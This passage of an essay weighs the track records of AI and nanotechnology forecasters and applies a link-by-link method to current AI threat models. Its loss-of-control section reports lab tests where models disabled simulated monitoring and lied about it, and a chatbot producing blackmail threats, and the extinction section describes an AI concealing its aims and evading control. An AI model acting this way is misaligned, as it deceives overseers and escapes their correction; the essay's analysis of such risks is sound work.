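Low scores matter most when people rely on a forecaster's judgement instead of their own. Garfinkel wrote most of his 2022 essay after Yudkowsky began saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He worried that people were deferring to Yudkowsky too much, especially newcomers, who might not know how widely opinions in the field varied. He argued that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time.

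Garfinkel thought the danger was real. He gave misaligned AI a low to middle single-digit percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, which he called extremely high. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments but objected to how confident Yudkowsky was in them.

He thought the forecast of deadly nanotechnology by 2010 was a fairly clear failure, as was the belief that Yudkowsky's own small team could build a superhuman AI at about the same time. He also cited Flare, a programming language that the Singularity Institute announced in 2001. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could. It has had no influence on today's AI systems.

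Garfinkel's more disputable examples come from later work. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described how he usually pictured AI arriving as "a brain in a box in a basement". He expected a few programmers to find deep insights and write an AI that could improve its own code without much computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and developers have since needed enormous amounts of both. Hanson didn't foresee modern neural networks either, and in the same debate he praised CYC, a project in which people typed in facts by hand.

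Yudkowsky also thought the economy could grow extremely fast once such an AI existed. When Hanson asked him about growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, he replied that this sounded wrong except at the very end. He expected it to take some years of work to reach a critical point, followed by growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI got nanotechnology, and more afterward. This is milder than the figure critics quote, but even two orders of magnitude means an economy a hundred times larger. Garfinkel thought the evidence for this forecast was far too weak. For instance, Yudkowsky had pointed out that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, but that is little evidence of how much computing it takes to produce a mind.

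Yudkowsky's defenders object that Garfinkel chose the examples because they were bad. Garfinkel said so himself, and granted that a complete review "would surely give a more positive impression". They also point out that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. Garfinkel replied that twenty isn't that young, and that Yudkowsky's old belief closely resembled his current one, since both times he saw an unusually high chance of imminent doom from a new technology.

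Yudkowsky also deserves some credit for disowning his early work. He would deserve more if he had publicly examined why he was so sure about 2010, which Garfinkel had never seen him do.

The best defence of Yudkowsky's record is that his later concern about AI looks much better than his earlier forecasts. He was arguing that advanced AI could be dangerous by default when few people took the idea seriously, and Garfinkel acknowledged that many other experts were now very concerned. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel's essay, called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He argued that most people have no bad forecasts to their name because they never said anything original enough to be wrong. Ngo also cited the number of people who had come to share Yudkowsky's view. This is weaker evidence, since people can be persuaded of things that turn out to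 be false, as many on the Extropians list were about assemblers.

### One miss or five

An invented example shows how much a failed forecast should matter. Suppose a reader starts out 50 percent confident that a forecaster is reliable. A reliable forecaster gets 30 percent of bold predictions wrong, and an overconfident one gets 80 percent wrong. By Bayes' rule, one miss lowers the reader's trust to

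(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 27%.

Five unrelated misses would be devastating:

0.3⁵ ÷ (0.3⁵ + 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.7%.

But suppose the forecaster predicted an assembler by 2015 and four things that would require one: cell-sized medical robots, uploads, the revival of frozen bodies, and machines that consume asteroids. If nobody builds the assembler, the other four predictions fail too, whether or not the forecaster is reliable. Those four failures are therefore no further evidence about the forecaster's reliability, and trust should stay at 27 percent. Drexler's reported forecasts for 2026 are close to this case.

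Successes also count for less when they rest on the same assumption. Someone who expects chips to keep improving can make ten predictions about phones, laptops and supercomputers, and all ten may come true together, which is closer to one success than to ten. Different people's forecasts can be linked in the same way, since seven friends who all trust the same book will tend to be wrong at the same time.

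Counting the five misses as one is slightly too lenient, though, because a careful forecaster would have told readers that all five predictions depended on the assembler.

Yudkowsky's two clear failures are more independent. The nanotechnology date depended on progress in chemistry and microscopy, while the AI date depended on his confidence in his own theory of intelligence. Treated as separate, they would lower trust in the invented example to

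0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.8²) = 0.09 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 12%.

This ignores how Garfinkel found the misses. Suppose a critic can look through twenty forecasts and report any two misses. Even a reliable forecaster has a 99 percent chance of getting at least two of the twenty wrong, so finding two misses hardly helps distinguish a reliable forecaster from an overconfident one. A reader who was 50 percent confident that the forecaster was reliable would still be 49.8 percent confident.

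The right answer is somewhere between 12 and 50 percent, probably nearer the lower end. Yudkowsky planned his life around the two forecasts Garfinkel cites and asked other people for money based on them, so they are among the first that anyone would check, even without knowing how they turned out.

### How much weight to give him

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he thought readers should correct for this and then still give him a good deal of weight. His example was an organisation whose value depends on whether a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are true. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of them and everyone else is 10 percent sure. A reader could halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45 percent, give it 30 percent of the weight, and arrive at

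0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%.

That is about twice the figure the reader would have reached by ignoring him. Ngo thought a factor of two was small compared with the other uncertainties in deciding which AI research to fund.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that the differences were often far larger. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic helps in only one in 10,000 futures. Such work therefore loses nearly all its value on Yudkowsky's view, but only half for someone who puts the risk from AI at 50 percent.

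Ngo's method takes much of the force out of Shah's example. If a reader gives 30 percent of the weight to Yudkowsky's figure, without even correcting it, and 70 percent to the estimate of 50 percent, humanity's chance of surviving AI is

0.3 × 0.01% + 0.7 × 50% ≈ 35%.

Pandemic prevention then loses about a third of the value it would have on the 50 percent estimate alone. A reader who adopted Yudkowsky's number outright would instead abandon pandemic prevention. Garfinkel's warning is therefore most useful to people who adopt one person's probability, as he feared newcomers were doing, and matters less to anyone who was already averaging several views.

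### The same people on AI and on other technologies

The overall scores combine forecasts on very different subjects. When the forecasts are separated by subject, most of these people did better on AI than on the other technologies, although the dates they gave for AI were often too early.

| Forecaster | On AI | On the other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2020 if nobody hurried, about 2008 or 2010 for his own team: too early | Nanotechnology by 2010: at least 16 years too early |
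| Bostrom | Hardware dates right; superintelligence by 2033 still open, and he gave it less than even odds | Assemblers by 2050: open, with no sign of one |
| Kurzweil | A computer that passes the Turing test by 2029: open, and now plausible | Advanced nanotechnology in 2025: missed |
| Hanson | Two to four centuries at the past rate: almost certainly far too long | Nanotechnology one to three centuries after 2013: open, and reasonable so far |

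Kurzweil's 2029 forecast, which Armstrong and Sotala quote as an example of an easily checked forecast, looked reckless to many people when he made it. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil's lists predicted too much change in hardware and biology, such as carbon nanotube chips, but that his predictions about software were generally much better. His predictions about speech recognition and everyday machine translation came true only shortly before 2019, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have made these predictions by extending the trends of 1999.

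An older study found a similar pattern on a larger scale. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the year 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the list independently, and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was "good" or better. Fewer than half of all the forecasts were accurate by that standard, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communications were.

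Computing forecasts probably did better because they could extend a measured trend. Bostrom could start from the speed of a real supercomputer and a known rate of doubling. Nobody had comparable numbers for assemblers, so forecasters had to guess when a series of unsolved problems would be solved. This is also why Yudkowsky or Kurzweil being right about AI is little reason to trust them on nanotechnology.

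Hanson is the exception in the table. He assumed that both fields would keep advancing at their past pace, so his predictions of progress were sensibly cautious for assemblers but much too cautious for AI.

The forecasters therefore deserve more trust on which technologies to take seriously than on when they will arrive. Yudkowsky identified AI as a danger early, but he was wrong about when it would arrive, how much computing it would take and what kind of team would build it. That record is a good reason to read his arguments closely, but not to give special weight to a figure like 99 percent.

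### A fair comparison with the sceptics

Low scores would look less damning if the sceptics had done worse. Checking this would require forecasts from both sides on the same questions, made at the same time and with probabilities attached, and very few exist from the 1990s. Smalley, for example, became the most famous critic of assemblers, but his only well-known date forecast is the earliest on the *Wired* panel.

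The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Imagine that in 2000 someone had asked whether assemblers would exist by the end of 2026, and whether computers would by then have proved famous unsolved theorems. These are invented answers:

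| Forecaster | Assemblers | Theorems | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 95% | 95% | 0.905 |
| Sceptic | 5% | 5% | 0.905 |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Someone who could tell them apart | 20% | 80% | 0.08 |

The enthusiast and the sceptic get the same score, and both do worse than someone who took no side on any question. Doubting everything scored perfectly on nanotechnology in this period but very poorly on AI. Most people polled at the 2006 Dartmouth conference thought machines able to simulate human intelligence were more than fifty years away or impossible, which already looks doubtful.

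A comparison with ordinary readers would also help. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* at school when it came out and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies marked this way would show how much Kurzweil added to what his readers already believed.

Some forecasters now keep better records. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is sceptical of many claims about AI, publishes dated forecasts and marks them every 1 January. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes sections on what he had nearly got wrong and what he had missed eight years earlier. Self-grading didn't work well for Kurzweil, but readers can check Brooks's marks against his original dated forecasts.

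The 2022 tournament on existential risk comes closer to a fair test, because specialists and experienced forecasters answered the same questions in advance. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, chose questions that resolve around 2024, 2030 and 2050 to see whether people who are accurate over a few years are also accurate over decades. It also offered bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting other participants' answers, hoping that one of these skills might identify good long-range forecasters sooner.

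The early results count against the cautious side. According to Future Perfect, a Vox newsletter, the median specialist expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median forecaster in 2035, but it happened in 2025. The newsletter also reported that François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of general intelligence in machines and had a reputation for doubting bold claims about AI, had shortened his own estimates after researchers made progress on what he considered the main obstacles.

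## What the record implies for current threat models

Someone who was wrong about assemblers can still be right about AI, so a forecaster's record can't settle whether a particular danger is real. Readers can also examine the threat model itself, the stated chain of events by which AI would cause serious harm. The old nanotechnology forecasts failed at steps that readers could have identified at the time, and readers can check current threat models in the same way.

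### Marking the links

Start by writing out the chain as separate events. Give each event a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have already happened, then multiply. For three events,

chance of harm = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The next step is to classify each link by the technology it depends on. A link depends on existing technology if people already use that technology for the purpose in question. It depends on a near extension if someone has done a smaller version of the same thing, or if a measured trend would lead to it within a few years. Otherwise, it depends on something not yet invented.

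Every step in the scenario in Bostrom's 1998 message, from the assembler to the sped-up upload, would have received the last mark. His supercomputer forecast from the same year extended a measured trend and came true.

The record therefore justifies giving less weight to links in a threat model that depend on uninvented technology, but it doesn't establish exactly how much less. The five researchers in *Wired* expected, on average, to wait 16 years for an assembler. After 31 years there still isn't one, so the wait is already almost twice as long as they expected. As a rough rule, a reader might double the expected wait for any technology that nobody has invented.

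Suppose a forecaster gives such a technology a 40 percent chance of arriving within ten years, assuming a constant rate of arrival. The chance that it has not arrived by then is 60 percent. Doubling the expected wait raises that to √0.6, or about 77 percent, so the chance of arrival within ten years falls to about 23 percent.

Now put that technology at the end of an invented chain. The first link rests on existing technology and has a probability of 90 percent, and the second is a near extension at 60 percent. The forecaster's own figure for the whole chain is

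0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 22%.

With the discount on the last link, it becomes

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 12%.

The chain as a whole has become less likely, as it should, because it can't work without its last link. But a reader who distrusted the forecaster and discounted all three links equally would put the chain's probability at about 6 percent. The record wouldn't support about two fifths of that reduction, which would come from doubting things that already exist or nearly do.

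Doubling the wait is only a rule of thumb from one field. AI was also an uninvented technology in 1995, and Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries shows how someone who discounted it heavily could go wrong. It is reasonable to lower the probability of a link that depends on an uninvented technology, but not to set it to zero.

The method is easy to misuse in two ways. The first is to split a threat model into so many steps that any conclusion looks unlikely. Ten steps at 80 percent each multiply to 11 percent, but an AI that has managed the first nine will probably manage the tenth, so later steps should usually get higher probabilities than they would on their own. The second is to lower the estimate because of a step that isn't necessary. AI advanced without the molecular computers or brain maps that many people thought it would have to wait for.

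### Several routes to the same harm

Most threat models have more than one route to disaster. Imagine three independent routes, with purely illustrative probabilities. The first needs an assembler and has a 0.02 chance of causing the harm. The other two use familiar technology and have a 0.10 chance each. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.206.

If assemblers turn out to be impossible, the first route disappears and the total becomes

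1 − (0.90 × 0.90) = 0.190.

Even if nanotechnology were the most discussed of the three routes, removing it would lower the total risk by less than two percentage points. It would eliminate the risk entirely only if every route needed an assembler.

Real routes are rarely independent. Suppose all three work only if the safeguards on AI fail, which has a 20 percent chance of happening. If they do fail, the routes have probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.50. Each route's overall probability is the same as before, but the total is now

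0.20 × (1 − 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.155.

So assuming independence made it look more likely that something would go wrong. It also understated the risk of two disasters at once, which would be much harder to deal with than one. The chance that both of the larger routes succeed is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 if they are independent, but 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05, five times as high, if they share a cause.

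A list of routes also leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, gives three reasons why this problem is hard to fix in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). If people can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, it doesn't take a superhuman mind to find it. People who know of a plausible route are often wise enough not to publish it. And a very convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster.

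One could add a fourth route to cover unknown ones. Giving it a probability of 0.05 would raise the total, assuming the routes are independent, from 0.206 to 0.246. The 0.05 would rest only on judgement, so it's best to keep it separate, where others can see it and argue about it.

Nielsen still counts grey goo among the plausible dangers. He argues that something like it has happened at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. These cases show that self-copying chemistry can transform a planet. But the oxygen took many millions of years to build up, so they provide little evidence about whether a machine could do the same in days.

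### Four current threat models

The table applies the marks to four threat models that researchers take seriously in 2026. The marks are judgements, and the evidence behind them varies a good deal.

| Threat model | Existing technology | Near extension | Not yet invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Finding weaknesses in software; writing malicious code | Long attacks on well-defended targets without human help | Nothing essential |
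| Biological misuse | Expert advice on demand | Novices completing the laboratory work; AI design of more dangerous pathogens | Nothing essential |
| Loss of control over AI agents | Agents with access to important systems | Working unsupervised for long periods; evading monitoring | An AI that can hold on to power against human resistance |
| New weapons after an intelligence explosion | Nuclear weapons; very small drones | Huge drone swarms | A century of progress in ten years; molecular assemblers |

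### Cyberattacks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, cites strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their attacks. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77 percent of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted in real software. An AI developer also reported an intrusion in which its models did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only for the most important decisions.

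Nobody had yet reported a general-purpose AI carrying out an attack alone from start to finish. In long operations, AI systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple errors.

Several kinds of cyberattack increased between 2024 and 2025, including ransomware and password theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled criminals. Attackers can also download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model, and run them where no company can monitor their use. By the end of 2025, AI had mostly made existing methods faster or larger in scale rather than creating new kinds of attack.

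Forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks don't depend on uninvented technology, so they need no discount for it. How much damage the attacks will do remains uncertain. The same AI that finds a weakness for an attacker can find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. But attackers can use a tool that fails half the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that defenders of essential services need reliable tools, and there is no agreed way to test AI tools for reliability.

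It is also hard to tell how much of the rise AI has caused. Companies might be detecting more attacks because their monitoring has improved. Incident reports show that attackers use AI, but rarely show whether an attack would have happened without it.

### Biological misuse

AI models know a great deal about biology. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, did better than 94 percent of specialists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Several companies added safeguards to their models that year because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon.

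Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the next link, the laboratory work, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with a list of goals but no other instructions. The tasks stood in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

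Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, although that difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

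The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people who had AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

This is the best public evidence on the link, and it is reassuring about the models of 2025 but much less so about those of 2026. At the top of the plausible range, AI would raise a 6.6 percent success rate to about 17 percent, which would matter a lot if many people were trying. The trial also tested beginners working alone, whereas a trained biologist with bad intentions might get more out of the same model.

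*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning by an international group of experts that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, because it is getting better at tasks such as designing pathogens. Some laboratory evidence supports this warning. Researchers have used a biological AI model to generate a heavily modified virus, although it infects only bacteria.

Drexler's critics doubted that anyone could build a tiny machine that copied itself and spread, but viruses already do both, so a biological attack would not require an assembler. Obtaining materials and doing the practical work are still serious obstacles, and nobody knows how fast better AI models will reduce them.

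### Losing control of AI agents

In the loss-of-control scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. For this to happen, an AI must be able to undermine control and tend to do so, and people must have deployed it where it can cause harm.

The last condition is the easiest to meet, since companies already let AI agents run code, use the internet and make purchases. On capability, the experts judged at the end of 2025 that AI systems couldn't yet work alone for long enough. But the length of task that an agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown roughly tenfold every two years. This is a clear case of a near extension, because the missing ability lies further along a trend that researchers are measuring.

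The evidence on whether models tend to misbehave came mainly from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. The tests were designed to provoke such behaviour. In ordinary use, an early version of one leading chatbot sometimes produced threats, and one user reported a message about blackmail and hacking. Nobody had intended this, but it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow anything more harmful.

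Multiplying separate guesses for these three conditions would understate the danger, because the conditions aren't independent. There is early evidence that more capable models are better at finding behaviour that their training rewards by mistake, and companies give more access to agents that work well. A model capable enough to be dangerous is therefore more likely than today's average model to meet the other two conditions.

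The experts list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence. They don't agree on which abilities would be enough for an AI to escape human control, or at what level. The first steps are close to existing technology, but it's unclear how many more there are between an agent that evades a monitor and an AI that nobody can stop.

### Extinction without nanotechnology

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to fill in some of those links in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one involving nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

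Nuclear weapons failed the test. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. Disease was more plausible, but the arithmetic is demanding. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave

8.1 billion × 0.0001 = 810,000 survivors,

and a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. An AI would need several pathogens and some way to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

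Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can already make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the amount of plastic people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

The weapons in these scenarios exist or nearly do, so proving that assemblers are impossible would not rule any of them out. The hard parts are the other things the AI would need to do. Vermeer's team concluded that it would have to adopt extinction as a goal, take control of the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. It would fail if it could not do all four.

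The last ability is the one not yet invented, since no machines can mine, generate power and make chips without people. If, for illustration, each of the four abilities had a 50 percent probability given the earlier ones, the probability of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Halving the last probability to 25 percent would halve the result to about 3 percent.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study makes the task look too hard, because an AI could take as long as it liked once people had permanently lost control. The AI could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in many genocides. This is a fair answer to the problem of survivors in remote places, and the extra time would also let the AI build the machines it lacks. But the objection assumes that people have already lost control and can't regain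 it. That is the step in the scenario with the least evidence, and the objection doesn't make it any more likely.

Extinction is also a very strict standard. Vermeer's team would not have counted a nuclear war that left a few million people alive as extinction. A threat model that ends in a billion deaths doesn't need an AI that can survive on its own, which is the most doubtful step in the extinction scenario.

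### New weapons after an intelligence explosion

The current threat model closest to those of the 1990s appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought. The paper argues that AI will probably match the combined research effort of human scientists within two decades. On current trends, AI research effort would then keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The result could be a century of technological progress in ten years, including new weapons.

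The argument is quantitative, which makes it easier to check than most of its predecessors. In a simple economic model, fitting a century of progress into ten years requires a 600-fold increase in research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In its conservative scenario, research effort increases 10-million-fold, a thousand times that requirement.

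For a century's work to fit into ten years, at most a tenth of it can depend on the speed of laboratory work, however many AI researchers there are. Defenders of the argument can answer that AI would plan better experiments, that companies would build more laboratories, and that mathematics or computer science could advance quickly even if medicine lagged. This is plausible, but nobody has seen research speed up tenfold in this way, so this step in the argument belongs with those that rely on something not yet invented.

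The link before it is also in doubt. When AI improves AI software, each improvement might make the next one easier, so that progress accelerates, or the gains might shrink each time and fade away. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates a roughly even chance of acceleration. Its conservative scenario assumes that this feedback loop doesn't occur.

The weapons it names are engineered pathogens, swarms of tiny drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, and atomically precise manufacturing, which is a newer name for molecular nanotechnology. Engineers can already build a winged drone the size of a bumblebee, and a lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar. Making billions of these drones is a manufacturing problem, and building a bigger nuclear arsenal would require only more factories.

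The case for atomically precise manufacturing is still Drexler's argument from living cells, which doesn't supply a date. In the new version of the forecast, the date comes from the expected speed-up of research. If Hanson was right that full nanotechnology was one to three centuries away at the old pace, it would take ten to thirty years at ten times that pace. It would probably take longer, because much of the work depends on slow experiments.

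Removing atomically precise manufacturing from the list would still leave the other three weapons. But it could also make those weapons cheaper, and a general speed-up of research would make all four arrive closer together. Treating the four as independent would hide the main worry that governments would have to deal with several of them at once.

### "If and then"

Philosophers argued about threat models of this kind long before capable AI existed. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised a pattern he found throughout the ethics of nanotechnology. A writer begins with a remote possibility (the "if"), moves to a consequence that people must deal with now (the "then"), and has dropped the "if" by the end of the sentence. One of Nordmann's examples was the claim that if molecular manufacturing could arrive within 20 to 50 years, the world needed to prepare for an age of abundance.

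Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thought that worrying about imaginary technologies did harm because people have a limited capacity for ethical concern, and the worry takes attention away from technologies that are already changing the world. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog, applied this objection to molecular nanotechnology.

Nordmann also complained that enthusiasts confused what the laws of physics allow with what people can build. Many readers made this mistake in the debate over assemblers, where they took Drexler's calculations about what physics allows as showing what people could build.

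He contrasted all this with global warming, which people took seriously after checking that the trend was real, and whose danger didn't depend on any new invention or scientific breakthrough. By that standard, AI-assisted cyberattacks clearly deserve attention now and biological misuse probably does too, but the forecast of a century of progress in ten years doesn't meet it.

But Nordmann's standard would also have screened out AI. He criticised Bostrom for arguing that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann thought this treated a lack of certainty as a reason to rate both outcomes as equally likely. With hindsight, Bostrom's modest advice was good. In 2007 AI and molecular manufacturing both looked like idle speculation, and a reader could not have used Nordmann's argument to decide which one to keep thinking about.

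One of Nordmann's smaller examples aged in a similar way. Paralysed patients could spell words through a brain-computer interface, and in four years the speed had risen from 2 to 40 bits a minute. According to the minutes of a workshop, at that rate patients might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann treated this as a careless use of Moore's law. In 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that a woman with an implant had reached 62 words a minute, a bit less than half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic about the date, but communication did become much faster.

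There is also a more basic reply to Nordmann. If people discussed only the technologies that exist or are likely, they would have no guidance for deciding which ones to develop, and would start thinking about some of the most important choices after somebody had already made them. Probability isn't the only thing that matters, either. A 1 percent chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of

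0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million lives,

while a 50 percent chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 500,000. Ignoring the first danger because it is unlikely would be a bad mistake.

This reply is right in principle, but it depends heavily on the 1 percent estimate. If the true figure is 0.001 percent, the expected loss is 10,000 lives and the ranking reverses. Evidence can correct an error of that size in an estimate for a cyberattack, but very little can correct it for a chain of uninvented technologies, as the forecasts of nanotechnological war showed.

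Grunwald takes a middle position in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*. He accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, but wants people to examine first what kind of knowledge a claim about the future rests on. He refuses to call the result applied ethics. Marking the links is a simple way to carry out that examination, and it lets researchers study a remote danger without treating it as an emergency.

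### Two ways to read the record

A sceptic can argue that experts are repeating an old mistake. In 2000 a small group of clever people reasoned from an uninvented technology to a catastrophe within about fifteen years, and some of them wanted to take enormous risks to prevent it. In 2025 one paper's argument still went from AI researchers that didn't yet exist, to a technology explosion that had never happened, to molecular machines that nobody knows how to build. The sceptic doesn't have to show that any of these developments is impossible, only that people have been much too confident about when such things would arrive, and that the more of them a conclusion depends on, the less weight it should have in policy today.

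Someone more worried can answer that the way the old forecasts failed should frighten people. Those who expected a long wait for AI often thought it first required an advance such as molecular computers, an understanding of the brain, or a theory of intelligence. Engineers instead built today's AI with graphics chips, a training method from the 1980s and a great deal of money, so the expected delays never came. The obstacles that reassure people now, such as the trouble AI agents have with long tasks, could disappear in the same way.

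Sceptics have also been badly wrong about inventions. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. Leahy said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." He was an expert in chemical explosives, but the atomic bomb relied on nuclear fission.

The worried reading is more convincing about AI's abilities, where researchers can measure progress and past obstacles have fallen quickly. It would be unwise to rely on agents staying clumsy for another ten years. But what a superintelligence would do to the physical world within months depends on factories, experiments and machines that don't exist, and the record of predicting those is poor, so the sceptical reading is more convincing there.

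The two readings also lead to different mistakes. A government that followed only the sceptical reading might wait for proof of a new weapon while criminals used ordinary AI to break into hospitals. One that followed only the worried reading might repeat Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 in a new form, and race to build a superintelligence before a rival could use one to invent something worse. Better passwords, faster software repairs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA make sense on either reading, but a race makes sense only if several technologies that don't yet exist all work and arrive on schedule.
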